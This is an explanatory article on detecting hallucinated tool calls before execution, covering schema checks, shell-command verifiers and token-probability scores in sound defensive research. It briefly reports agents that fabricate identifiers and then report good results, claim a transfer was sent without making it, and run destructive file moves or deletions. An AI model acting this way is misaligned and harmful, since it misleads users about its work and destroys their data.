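# Detecting hallucinated tool calls before they execute

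## What a hallucinated tool call is and how a detector is scored

A large language model produces text. The software around it can act on some of that text, for example by searching a database, sending an email, editing a file or moving money. The text that triggers such an action is a tool call. In it, the model names a function and its arguments, and the software then executes the function. An agent is a model that works through a task by making tool calls.

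A hallucinated tool call names a missing or unsuitable tool, or has arguments that the request and context do not support. It can still be well formed. A reader may notice a wrong sentence in a chat, but a wrong call may change something before anyone looks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) lists money transfers and data deletion as effects that may be irreversible. A detector is any rule, score, classifier or model that rates a proposed call before it runs.

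### From request to execution

Suppose a customer types "Send Maria the £250 I owe her" into the assistant in a bank's app. The bank's software sends the message to the model with a list of tool definitions. In the format described in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, each definition has a name, a description of when to use the tool, and a JSON Schema that specifies the arguments and their types in machine-readable form. This bank defines three tools. `find_payee` looks up a saved contact's account number, `transfer_funds` takes an eight-digit account number and an amount, and `request_funds` asks another person for money.

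A sound sequence starts with a call to `find_payee`. The bank's software runs the lookup and returns Maria's number, and the model then writes:

`{"name": "transfer_funds", "arguments": {"account": "20418837", "amount": 250}}`

The call alone does not move any money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own." The bank's software reads the call, makes the transfer and sends the result back to the model, which writes either another call or a reply to the customer. A detector checks the call after the model writes it and before the bank's software executes it.

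Developers can check a tool call before it executes only if their own code runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the developer's software receives the response.

### Kinds of error

The model can make errors at several points in the transfer. A schema check, which compares the call with the tool definitions, finds only some of them.

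| Error | Example | Schema check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent tool | `send_money`, which the bank never defined | Catches it |
| Unsuitable tool | `request_funds`, which asks Maria for £250 | Lets it through |
| Missing argument | No amount | Catches it |
| Invalid argument | "two hundred and fifty" in a number field | Catches it |
| Invented value | Eight plausible digits that nobody supplied | Lets it through |

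Providers can also stop a model from writing calls that break the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how this works, using a method called constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a grammar, works out after each token which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. On OpenAI's own benchmark of complex schemas, its model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the constraint added. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same guarantee for Claude. The tool name always comes from the list of available tools, and a field for the number of passengers on a booking always holds a number such as 2 rather than the text "2" or "two".

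None of this catches the mistaken choice of `request_funds`, because it is a legitimate tool and the schema has no information about what the customer wanted. An invented account number passes for much the same reason. Developers can attach a pattern to a text field and limits to a number, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, so the bank could require eight digits and cap the amount at £1,000. But there are 100 million eight-digit combinations, and the schema doesn't link any of them to Maria. If the bank instead permitted only the account numbers of the customer's saved payees, the model couldn't use an invented number, but it could still pick the wrong payee.

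Strict schemas may even add to the problem. OpenAI's strict mode requires developers to mark every field as required, so the model returns a value for each one. If the model starts a `transfer_funds` call without having Maria's account number, it cannot omit the field under the grammar, unless the developer has allowed an empty ("null") value. OpenAI warns that following a schema can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. Anthropic has warned developers that its Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

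Calls that break the format tend to fail harmlessly. Ye and colleagues exclude from their tests any call that the Python interpreter cannot parse, 3.4% of outputs on their combined test set, because such a call never executes. A call with an invented value does execute, and the result can look normal. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an example from a manufacturing analytics platform. A user asked about defects at a bonding station, and the agent queried a plausible but made-up identifier and got zero rows. It treated the empty result as an absence of failures and reported excellent quality, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. In a controlled experiment with 72 calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values.

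Schema errors are also a small share of hallucinated calls in at least one setting, software engineering. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,595 confirmed hallucinated calls by a coding agent, of which 12.7% broke a tool's schema. More than 85% rested on false assumptions about files, folders or Python code, and a rule can test many of these assumptions against the live system.

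Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) include the errors in the table and add "tool bypass", in which the model produces an answer itself instead of calling the tool. In the bank's app, the model might tell the customer that the money has been sent without ever calling `transfer_funds`. A detector that rates proposed calls can't catch this error because there is no call to rate. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) use two broad classes, tool-selection and tool-usage hallucinations. Within tool usage, they count made-up argument names separately from schema violations and wrong values.

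The same call can get opposite labels. Suppose the model guesses Maria's account number and happens to be right. Healy and colleagues label a call by comparing it with a reference answer, so they would count this one as correct. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, would still count it as a hallucination, because they look only at whether the user supplied the value, explicitly or implicitly. In their example, a user says "I want to fly to Sydney", and a booking that already has a departure city and a date is hallucinated, even if both are sensible. Shan and colleagues count a call as hallucinated if it assumes something false about the environment, such as the existence of a file. Applied to banking, that test would pass a transfer to a stranger as long as the account existed.

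### What a detector can observe

A detector can use five sources of evidence before the transfer runs. The first is the text, which includes the call, the conversation and the tool definitions. The second is token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text it wrote. A low probability on a digit of the account number suggests that the model could easily have written a different one. The third is the model's internal state. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these vectors or on the model's attention patterns. Fourth, the detector can sample the same call several times and compare the results. Ten attempts that yield ten different account numbers would suggest that the number is hallucinated. Fifth, a checker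 model, which may be a separate model or the same model with a second prompt, can judge the proposed call.

These sources require different amounts of computation. Healy and colleagues' probe adds almost no computation because it reads hidden states that the model already computes while writing the call. Ye and colleagues' sampling methods draw ten samples per request, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples.

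Access matters at least as much. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use all five sources, but a customer of a closed model sees less. For each call, OpenAI documents an identifier, a function name and the arguments, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three equivalent fields. Neither list includes token probabilities or hidden states. OpenAI's chat format has a field for token log probabilities, but it is empty in the sample response OpenAI published in 2024. Such a customer can count on the text, further samples and a checker model, and the last two require extra model calls.

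### Scoring a detector

Suppose the bank collects 100 proposed transfers, has staff check each one by hand, and then runs a detector over them.

| | Detector flags | Detector lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Correct calls | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all proposed calls that are wrong, here 10%. Recall is the share of wrong calls that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The two wrong calls it lets through are misses. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are wrong, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. A clerk who reviews the 17 flagged transfers will therefore find that nine are correct. These nine are false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of correct calls that the detector flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%.

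Many papers also report F1 and accuracy. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, and it is 0.59 here. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it is a poor guide when wrong calls are rare. This detector's accuracy is 89%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

Base rates vary widely in practice, and a detector's precision varies with them. Qi and colleagues found that four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of queries, and two small models for 19.4% and 22.7%. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name, the strong models' rates rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%, and the small models' rose to about 50%. The coding-agent calls that Shan and colleagues examined had a base rate of 7.9% (9,595 of 120,801), but about four-fifths of the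 runs in that sample had failed at their task, so it is probably not typical of everyday use. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh used two test sets in which invented arguments made up 35.0% and 20.7%, and they attribute part of their detector's fall in F1 from 0.870 to 0.670 to that difference.

Most detectors give each call a risk score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a call is flagged. A stricter threshold catches more wrong calls but also flags more correct ones. Whether the software blocks a flagged call, sends it back to the model for repair, or escalates it to a person is a separate decision. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank calls without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random wrong call gets a higher risk score than a random correct one. The bank's 10 wrong and 90 correct transfers form 900 such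 pairs, and if the wrong call has the higher score in 720 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch only a modest share of hallucinated calls when false alarms have to be rare. The detector that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh built has an AUROC of 0.966 on one small model. When they allowed it to flag only 1% of the calls without an invented argument, it caught 38.7% of the calls with one. Under the same limit, a checker model with an AUROC of 0.915 caught 28.3%, and a simple probe with an AUROC of 0.782 caught 3.8%.

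A detector's AUROC on a mix of tasks also cannot be found by averaging its AUROCs on the separate tasks. The detector may rank calls well within transfers and within balance enquiries, yet give every balance enquiry a higher risk score than most transfers, so a single threshold works badly for both. Ye and colleagues test on mixed tasks for this reason, since setting a different threshold for each kind of request would generally be impractical.

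A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often calls are actually correct. For example, of the calls it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group calls by the detector's stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

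A perfectly calibrated detector can also be useless. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, imagine a system in which 70% of calls are correct and the detector assigns 70% confidence to every call. Its confidence matches the frequency of correct calls exactly, but a bank using it could not tell which transfers to stop. A threshold below 70% would let every call execute, including the 30 in every 100 that are wrong, and a threshold above 70% would block them all. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of calls is tied.

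Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that one can rescale a detector's scores to match observed frequencies, and the AUROC does not change as long as the calls stay in the same order. Rescaling cannot, however, separate calls that all have the same score.

Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. For Subramani and colleagues, the positive decision is to execute, so a false positive is a wrong call that runs (a miss), and a false negative is a correct call that the agent holds back. For Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, the positive class is the hallucination, so a false positive is a correct call flagged as a hallucination (a false alarm). A false positive rate of 1% therefore means that 1% of wrong calls run in the first usage, and that the detector interrupts 1% of correct calls in the second. Subramani and colleagues also report an "AUC" that is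 not AUROC. It averages the net benefit of the agent's decisions over all thresholds. An agent that never executes anything scores 0, so their best result of 0.144 is better than doing nothing, whereas an AUROC of 0.144 would be far worse than guessing.

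## Checking shell commands against the installed tools

Unlike the bank's assistant, which had three narrow tools, a coding agent often does most of its work through one broad tool that runs a line of text in a shell, the program that executes typed commands. A schema check helps little here, because any text satisfies the schema. A detector can get better evidence from the computer itself, since the shell can look up which programs exist and most programs can list the options they accept. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how many invalid commands a detector can catch from that evidence alone, without using a model.

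The command `grep -rn --ignore-case "refund" src/` searches every file in the folder `src` for the word "refund". The program is `grep`. The items that begin with a dash are flags, which change how the program behaves. A short flag has one dash and one letter, and a long flag has two dashes and a word. `-rn` is two short flags, `-r` and `-n`, written together.

### The benchmark

Althoubi's benchmark contains 9,930 commands for 482 programs installed on one Linux machine. Of these, 1,986 are valid, and they come from tldr pages, a collection of example commands that volunteers write and maintain. Althoubi then altered commands to produce 1,986 invalid ones of each of four kinds. Applied to the `grep` command, the alterations could look like this:

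| Kind of error | Example | Test that confirms the error | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent program | `grpe -rn "refund" src/` | `which` finds no such program | 100% |
| Malformed syntax | `grep -rn "refund src/` | `bash -n` rejects it | 100% |
| Invalid long flag | `grep --ignore-caps "refund" src/` | The help text has no such flag | 91.6% |
| Invalid short flag | `grep -j "refund" src/` | The help text has no such flag | 91.6% |

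The labels must be independent of the detector, which Althoubi calls a verifier. If a researcher labelled commands as invalid because the verifier's rules rejected them, the verifier would score perfectly even if its rules were wrong. Althoubi therefore used valid commands written by people and confirmed each invalid one with the tests in the table.

The separation is only partial because the verifier relies on the same `which`, `bash -n` and help text. Its perfect recall on the first two kinds of error follows from the design of the benchmark. The false alarm rate of the flag check is more informative, since the volunteers wrote their examples without knowing about the verifier. These examples could not test the existence check for false alarms, because Althoubi kept only those whose programs were all installed.

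### Three checks in order

The verifier first checks syntax with Bash's `-n` option, which *The Set Builtin* in GNU's Bash manual describes as reading commands without executing them. Bash itself therefore finds the unclosed quotation mark, and Althoubi did not need to write separate syntax rules.

Next, `which` searches the folders where the shell looks for programs. If it finds no `grpe`, the command cannot run as written.

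For the flag check, the verifier extracts a list of each program's flags once, from the program's `--help` and `-h` output and its manual page. It then looks up every flag in the proposed command. It keeps separate lists for subcommands, because `git commit` accepts different flags from `git` alone. For about 9% of programs, the verifier finds no flags in the text and abstains, letting the command through without a verdict. Althoubi attributes the missed flag errors to these gaps.

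With all three checks, the verifier flagged 95.8% of the invalid commands and 10.0% of the valid ones. It took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. The first command for a program can take much longer, up to 2.85 seconds in 95% of cases, because the verifier must first read the help text and store the list.

Precision was 97.5%, but 80% of the commands in the benchmark are invalid. If an agent got only 50 of every 1,000 commands wrong, a verifier with the same detection and false-positive rates would flag 48 of those and 95 valid commands, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

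### Exact and uncertain checks

The three checks differ greatly in reliability, as Althoubi found by running them in different combinations.

| Checks in use | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and existence | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, existence and long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

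The syntax and existence checks each test for the exact property that makes a command invalid. Together they catch half of the errors with no false alarms. That share reflects the benchmark's four equal groups, and it would be much lower for an agent that often invents flags but rarely misspells a program name.

The flag check is uncertain because it compares the command with an incomplete list of flags. It accounts for the rest of the recall and all 198 false alarms. Each time, the program accepts the flag, but Althoubi's software had failed to extract it from the help text. The false alarms are spread over 95 programs, with at most eight for any one, so removing most of them would require better extraction from help text, not a correction for a single program.

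About 30% of the false alarms involve one dash followed by several characters, which can be two flags, as in `grep -rn`, or a single flag, as in `find -name`. Help text often doesn't show which is meant. When Althoubi set the verifier to abstain on all such items, the false alarm rate fell from 10.0% to 7.0% and recall stayed at 95.8%.

Recall could not have fallen, because none of the errors that Althoubi inserted had this form. The verifier would now let through a misspelled flag like the one in `find . -nmae "*.txt"`. The number of real errors it misses by abstaining is therefore unknown.

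### When to block and when to warn

Althoubi proposes that the software block any command that fails the syntax or existence check. If only a flag looks wrong, it would let the command run and attach a warning that the agent can act on. On the benchmark, this policy would block half of the invalid commands and let nearly all the other invalid commands run with a warning. Every valid command would run, 7.0% of them with an unnecessary warning.

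This division is sensible if programs usually reject unknown flags, since the agent then gets an error message and can try again. But Althoubi notes that a command with a hallucinated flag may instead do something slightly different from what the agent intended. A developer might prefer to block destructive commands on suspicion too.

Althoubi's claim that the policy makes a wrong block impossible holds only for complete commands in an ordinary session. The same paper notes that `which` does not find aliases (user-defined shortcuts), shell functions, or programs in folders the session has added to its search path. It also notes that `bash -n` rejects a fragment that later input would complete. Althoubi recommends abstaining in these cases, which requires software that can recognise them.

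### Failures that raise no error

Blocking a valid command wastes one of the agent's steps, but letting a wrong command run can do much more harm, particularly if it produces no error message. Althoubi calls this a silent failure, in which the action has the wrong effect and neither the agent nor the software around it receives any signal.

According to a user's report in the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1178*), Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as if the folder existed. It then moved the user's files to that path one by one. Moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file, so each move overwrote the result of the last, and only one file survived.

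To measure silent failures directly, Althoubi ran a second experiment with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi set the correct final version of each file in advance, then changed the file's indentation or shifted its lines before applying the edit, to simulate a file changing after the agent read it. After a shift of one line, edits that named line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never corrupted a file silently, because the software rejected them when it couldn't find the text, but only 17.6% of them succeeded on the altered files.

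Looser text matching raised the success rate to 97.7%, but it put 2.3% of edits in the wrong place. Althoubi built a stricter version that accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the second-best match. This version made one silent error in 8,320 trials, and its success rate on altered files was about half that of the looser matching.

### Errors that real models make

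Althoubi's invalid commands are artificial. The study also tested 42 commands from a Claude model, but all were valid, so they provide no evidence about recall on a model's own errors.

Models invent flags, at least for unfamiliar programs. In *KaliBench*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-Max write example commands for security tools from the tools' documentation. In an initial manual inspection, more than half of the commands contained a hallucinated or misspelled flag, such as `--silent` where the program accepts `--silence`. Other models they tested repeatedly used long forms of flags that exist only in short form, confused singular and plural names, and wrote ordinary arguments as flags. A lookup in a complete list of flags would catch all of these errors.

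The same documentation can also prevent errors. When Li and colleagues listed 20 candidate tools by name in the prompt, an average of 28.3% of the open-weight models' commands exactly matched the reference. Adding the tools' documentation to the prompt raised that average to 73.1%.

The best evidence on errors in real agent runs comes from StateMirror, Shan and colleagues' detector for coding agents. Without using a model, it extracts a call's assumptions about files and Python code and checks each one against the live system. In a test on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four agents, it flagged 72.2% of the hallucinated calls and 5.8% of the correct ones (64 of 1,107), with a median time of 1.5 milliseconds. Of three checker models, the one with the highest F1 score flagged 53.5% of the hallucinated calls and 29.8% of the correct ones, with a median time of 17.7 seconds.

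Much of that result depends on the lookup. When Shan and colleagues flagged every assumption without checking it, recall rose to 97.9%, but the false alarm rate also rose, to 89.9%. A conventional code checker that didn't consult the project's files caught 2.5% of the hallucinated calls.

StateMirror's recall is well below the 95.8% that Althoubi reports, partly because its rules miss some of the assumptions in real calls. For example, they do not extract command-line flags, which Althoubi's help-text lookup would cover. StateMirror does cover missing files, which Althoubi's verifier ignores. StateMirror's recall was even lower, at 53.2%, in runs that eventually succeeded, because more of the errors in those runs depended on conditions that arose only while the code was running.

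Shan and colleagues also measured what happens after StateMirror flags a call. They showed agents 100 hallucinated calls with StateMirror's explanation of each error, and the agents repaired 95. Then they replayed 79 tasks and blocked the flagged calls. The agents used 15.8% less time and 11.8% fewer tokens than when the calls ran, but they solved 48 tasks either way. In these runs, the agents would have recovered from many of the errors anyway, and blocking mainly saved time and tokens.

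### Valid commands that nobody wanted

Like a schema check, these rules test whether a command is valid, not whether it does what the user asked. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a command that deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three paths are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. The syntax is correct, `rm` is installed, and `-r` and `-f` are real flags. Althoubi's verifier would let the command through, and so would a rule that required every path to exist.

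Less dramatic errors pass in the same way. A model compared the KaliBench commands with the documentation, and the researchers ran them in an isolated environment, but a final review found that 4.9% were still invalid. Some used a real flag that had the wrong effect, and others swapped the input and output files.

A command can also be correct when the model writes it but fail later. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied commands that pass through a second shell, as happens when an agent sends one to another machine. If the software does not escape the quotation marks and dollar signs, the second shell interprets them again and may execute something different. This step alone reduced the share of successful commands by 55 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that scans shell code for mistakes, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that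 worked directly but failed in the second shell, because each was well formed on its own. Correct escaping restored every result.

A program's own report of success can't reliably replace a check. In QuoteBench, between 23.4% and 47.0% of failed runs ended with a success exit code even though the files or other results were wrong. Althoubi leaves the question of whether a command does what was intended to tests, human review or a second model, any of which can follow after lightweight rules have removed the commands that could never have worked.

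## Scoring a call by its token probabilities

Token probabilities can show when the model could easily have written a different valid call. A lookup can't show this because it only checks whether the call the model wrote is valid. The bank's model may give the first digits of Maria's account number a probability of 0.99 if the number is in the conversation, but only 0.60 if several saved payees fit the request about equally well.

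Using the probabilities also takes little extra compute, because the model already calculates them while writing the call. Ye and colleagues could score all of one model's calls on any set of tasks in under a minute on a laptop.

### From token probabilities to one score

A call has many tokens, so a detector has to combine their probabilities into one number. Ye and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. All three start from the negative log-likelihood of a token, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token in view of the request and everything it had already written. This quantity is 0 when p is 1, and it grows as p falls: 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.11 for 0.90 and 0.51 for 0.60. For a call of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the scores are:

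| Score | Formula | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) | Product of all the token probabilities |
| Average | −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L | Geometric mean of the token probabilities |
| Maximum | Largest single value of −ln p | Lowest token probability |

A higher score means a riskier call. The last column gives the same information as a probability, which is easier to read.

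Suppose the `transfer_funds` call takes 12 tokens. The model gives ten of them a probability of 0.99, another 0.90, and the first token of the account number 0.60. The negative log probabilities sum to 0.72 and average 0.06. The table below shows the equivalent probabilities for this call and for a longer one with the same two uncertain tokens.

| Call | Product | Per-token average | Lowest token |
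|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens: ten at 0.99, one at 0.90, one at 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 40 tokens: 38 at 0.99, one at 0.90, one at 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The product is the chance that the model would write exactly this call if it sampled each token according to its probabilities. A product of 0.49 suggests that some other call was about as likely. The average of 0.94 doesn't reveal the doubtful token, since twelve tokens at 0.94 each would have the same average. The lowest probability does reveal it, but doesn't reflect the other tokens.

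Length affects the scores differently. In the 40-token call, the account number's tokens are no less probable, but the product falls because it includes 28 more factors slightly below 1. The average rises because the extra tokens dilute the two uncertain ones. Only the lowest probability stays the same.

### The benchmark

Ye and colleagues took their tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark that pairs requests and tool definitions with reference answers. They used five of its sets:

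| Set | Requests | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 | Call the one tool on offer | Find a triangle's area from its base and height |
| Multiple | 200 | Choose one tool from several | Choose between tools for triangles and circles |
| Parallel | 200 | Make several calls | Play two artists for 20 and 15 minutes |
| Parallel-Multiple | 200 | Choose tools and make several calls | Look up historical events and the value of two sculptures |
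| Irrelevance | 240 | Make no call, because the tool cannot help | Find a triangle's area with only a body-mass-index tool |

The tests used eight open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote its most probable token at every step, and the three scores rate the resulting output.

The benchmark's software judges correctness by parsing the output into an abstract syntax tree, a structured record of each function and its arguments, and comparing the tree with the reference answer. Differences in spacing or in the order of named arguments do not matter. One wrong tool, wrong value or missing call makes the whole output incorrect.

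The Irrelevance set needs separate treatment, because a model that always declines would get every request right. Ye and colleagues kept only the requests for which a model made a call, which is always an error in this set, and mixed these with the other sets. The smallest Qwen model made a call for 215 of the 240 requests, and a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did so for 37.

### How well the scores rank calls

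The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the eight models. The last column shows a deliberately crude baseline that treats longer outputs as riskier.

| Tasks | Sum | Average | Maximum | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
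| All four combined | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| All four plus Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The sum did best on the combined tasks, with an AUROC of 0.76. Asking the same model whether its answer was right and using the probability of "true" as the score gave 0.68. Semantic entropy, which compares ten samples of the same call, had no clear advantage over the sum.

The differences between the sum and the average on individual tasks are too small to mean much, given standard errors of about 0.05. The gap is wider on the combined tasks, probably in part because of length. The models got about 92% of Simple requests right but only 79% of Parallel-Multiple requests, whose answers contain more calls and so more tokens. The sum tends to rise with length, so it gives these harder requests higher risk scores even when no single token is especially doubtful, an effect the average removes.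 The baseline fits this explanation, since length alone scores 0.61 on the combined tasks and 0.49 to 0.58 on individual tasks. Once the errors from the Irrelevance set are included, length is no longer informative, and the average does nearly as well as the sum.

A bank with a different mix of requests might therefore see a smaller advantage from using the sum. If its longest calls were its most routine, the length effect would make the sum perform worse.

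All the scores depend on a small number of tokens. The average token probability was 0.97 in the benchmark's function calls, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered general-knowledge questions in prose. The tool definitions in the prompt restrict what the model can sensibly write, so most tokens have a probability close to 1. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining uncertainty is typically in fewer than five tokens, including those connected with the error.

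### Restricting the score to meaningful tokens

Some of those uncertain tokens have nothing to do with whether the call is right. In one Parallel-Multiple request, however, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up historical events and the value of two sculptures by Rodin. In the last call, it added `year=1882`, an argument that is not in the reference answer. `year` was one of the few tokens the model gave a lower probability, so the sum partly reflected the error.

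The sum also included uncertainty about punctuation. Earlier in the same output, the model wrote `=["` to open a list, and its second choice was `=['`. Python treats the two kinds of quotation mark identically, so the choice could not affect the result, but the uncertainty about it still raised the risk score.

Ye and colleagues therefore tried scoring only the tokens that decide something about the call:

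- whether the model makes a call at all, and how many calls it makes
- which tool it names
- which arguments it includes, and how many
- which values it gives them

They leave out tokens that the format requires, such as an equals sign, and tokens that only complete a name. For example, once the model has started to write `sculpture`, the rest of the word follows from the tool definition. If the token with probability 0.90 in the 12-token transfer were a quotation mark, leaving it out would raise the product from 0.49 to 0.54.

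Fixed rules select the tokens, and these rules have to match the format of a model's calls. Ye and colleagues wrote one set for the Python-style calls of the Qwen and Gemma models and another for Ministral's JSON. To see how much work a new format would take, they gave GPT-5.2 the Python rules and some sample outputs and asked it to write the JSON rules. Its rules selected nearly the same tokens as their own JSON rules, and the AUROC differed by 0.001 on average.

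Leaving out tokens improved calibration. On the combined tasks, the calibration error of the product fell from 0.147 to 0.091. The product tends to be underconfident because it multiplies many numbers below 1, and leaving out tokens removes some of those factors. The lowest token probability was already better calibrated, and its error fell from 0.075 to 0.053. The per-token average was the worst calibrated of the three. It was heavily overconfident, as expected when token probabilities average 0.97 and fewer than 90% of outputs are correct.

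The effect on ranking is much less certain. Mean AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on the combined tasks, and from 0.78 to 0.80 with the Irrelevance errors included. But when the researchers compared the two versions of the score on each model, the median change on the combined tasks was zero, and the difference was not statistically significant on any of the ten sets and combinations they tested. Since the mean rose but the median change was zero, a few models probably account for most of the improvement. With only eight models, the test could have missed a small real effect.

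Ye and colleagues' abstract on Apple's website lists the restriction as an improvement to probability scores. Their revised paper, which includes the significance test, concludes that the restriction leaves ranking essentially unchanged and mainly helps calibration.

There may still be a benefit among the riskiest calls, the ones a developer would withhold. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the achievable error reduction each score delivers as the software withholds up to 30% of outputs. A result of 0 is no better than withholding at random, and 1 is perfect. On the combined tasks, the average and the maximum both scored 0.29, the sum 0.40, and the sum over meaningful tokens 0.44. The sum over meaningful tokens beat the ordinary sum in all ten sets and combinations, but the researchers did not test these gains for significance.

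The `year=1882` example also shows why fixed rules should run before a probability score. The sculpture tool accepts only the sculpture and the artist as arguments, so a strict schema check would have rejected the call. Ye and colleagues included parseable calls that break a tool's schema in their tests, so their AUROC covers some errors that a developer could catch without probabilities. It may be higher or lower for the remaining errors.

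### What withholding uncertain calls achieves

Ye and colleagues also tested withholding the 30% of outputs with the highest risk scores, using the sum over meaningful tokens as the score. Accuracy on Simple tasks rose from just under 92% to 96%.

Per 1,000 calls, that means about 80 would be wrong if the software executed everything. If it withholds 300 and executes 700, about 28 of the executed calls are wrong. The software has avoided 52 errors, and it has also withheld 248 correct calls. The same calculation for the other tasks, using the rounded accuracies that Ye and colleagues report, gives:

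| Tasks | Accuracy before and after | Errors avoided per 1,000 | Correct outputs withheld | Errors that still run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92% → 96% | 52 | 248 | 28 |
| Multiple | 90% → 95% | 65 | 235 | 35 |
| Parallel | 84% → 90% | 90 | 210 | 70 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 79% → 86% | 112 | 188 | 98 |
| All four plus Irrelevance | 80% → 90% | 130 | 170 | 70 |

On Simple tasks, recall is 65%, precision is 17%, and the false alarm rate is 27%. Withholding 300 calls at random would have avoided about 24 errors, and using the score to choose them avoids roughly twice as many. Precision is higher on the harder tasks, mainly because errors are more common there.

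On Simple tasks, the software holds up nearly five correct calls for each wrong one it stops. A bank might accept that for large transfers, where a clerk can check the account number in a minute and a mistake may be impossible to reverse, but it would make little sense for balance enquiries.

Withholding more calls does not remove every error. When Ye and colleagues executed only the 10% of outputs with the lowest risk scores, about 2% were still wrong on Simple and Multiple tasks, 5% on Parallel and 7% on Parallel-Multiple. The model gave high probabilities to all the tokens of these incorrect answers, so no threshold would catch them and still let a useful number of calls run.

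Token probabilities also contain information that the text of the calls lacks. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models answer each request several times and trained a classifier to replace unreliable calls with "I don't know". They scored each correct call as 1, each incorrect call as −1 and each abstention as 0, then averaged the scores. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding features based on token probabilities to the text-based ones raised the average score on seven of eight test sets.

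The largest gain was on the Irrelevance set, where the score was 0.025 without a filter, 0.042 with a text-only filter, and 0.217 with one that also used token probabilities. Adding the model's hidden states raised it to 0.229. In Ye and colleagues' results, the sum's AUROC similarly rose from 0.77 on Simple tasks alone to 0.81 when they added the Irrelevance errors. Token probabilities seem particularly useful for detecting calls that the model should not have made at all.

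### Conversations with several turns

Every request in Ye and colleagues' benchmark is a single turn, with all the information and tools in the prompt. The bank's assistant may instead ask which Maria the customer means, look up the payee and read the result before writing the transfer. An error at any of these steps can make the outcome wrong, even if the model assigns high probability to every token of the last call.

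Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested token-probability scores for five models on multi-turn conversations. They used the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark and three sets from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. They scored the tokens of the tool call or message in each turn, then combined the turn scores into one by taking the mean, the lowest value, the first or last turn, or a weighted average. They then checked how well this combined score predicted whether the whole task succeeded.

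Of 240 results, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. In 21 of these, the entire 95% confidence interval was below 0.5. On the Berkeley tasks, the better scores reached 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the models. On the customer-service tasks, no way of combining the turns worked reliably, and the best fixed rule averaged 0.53.

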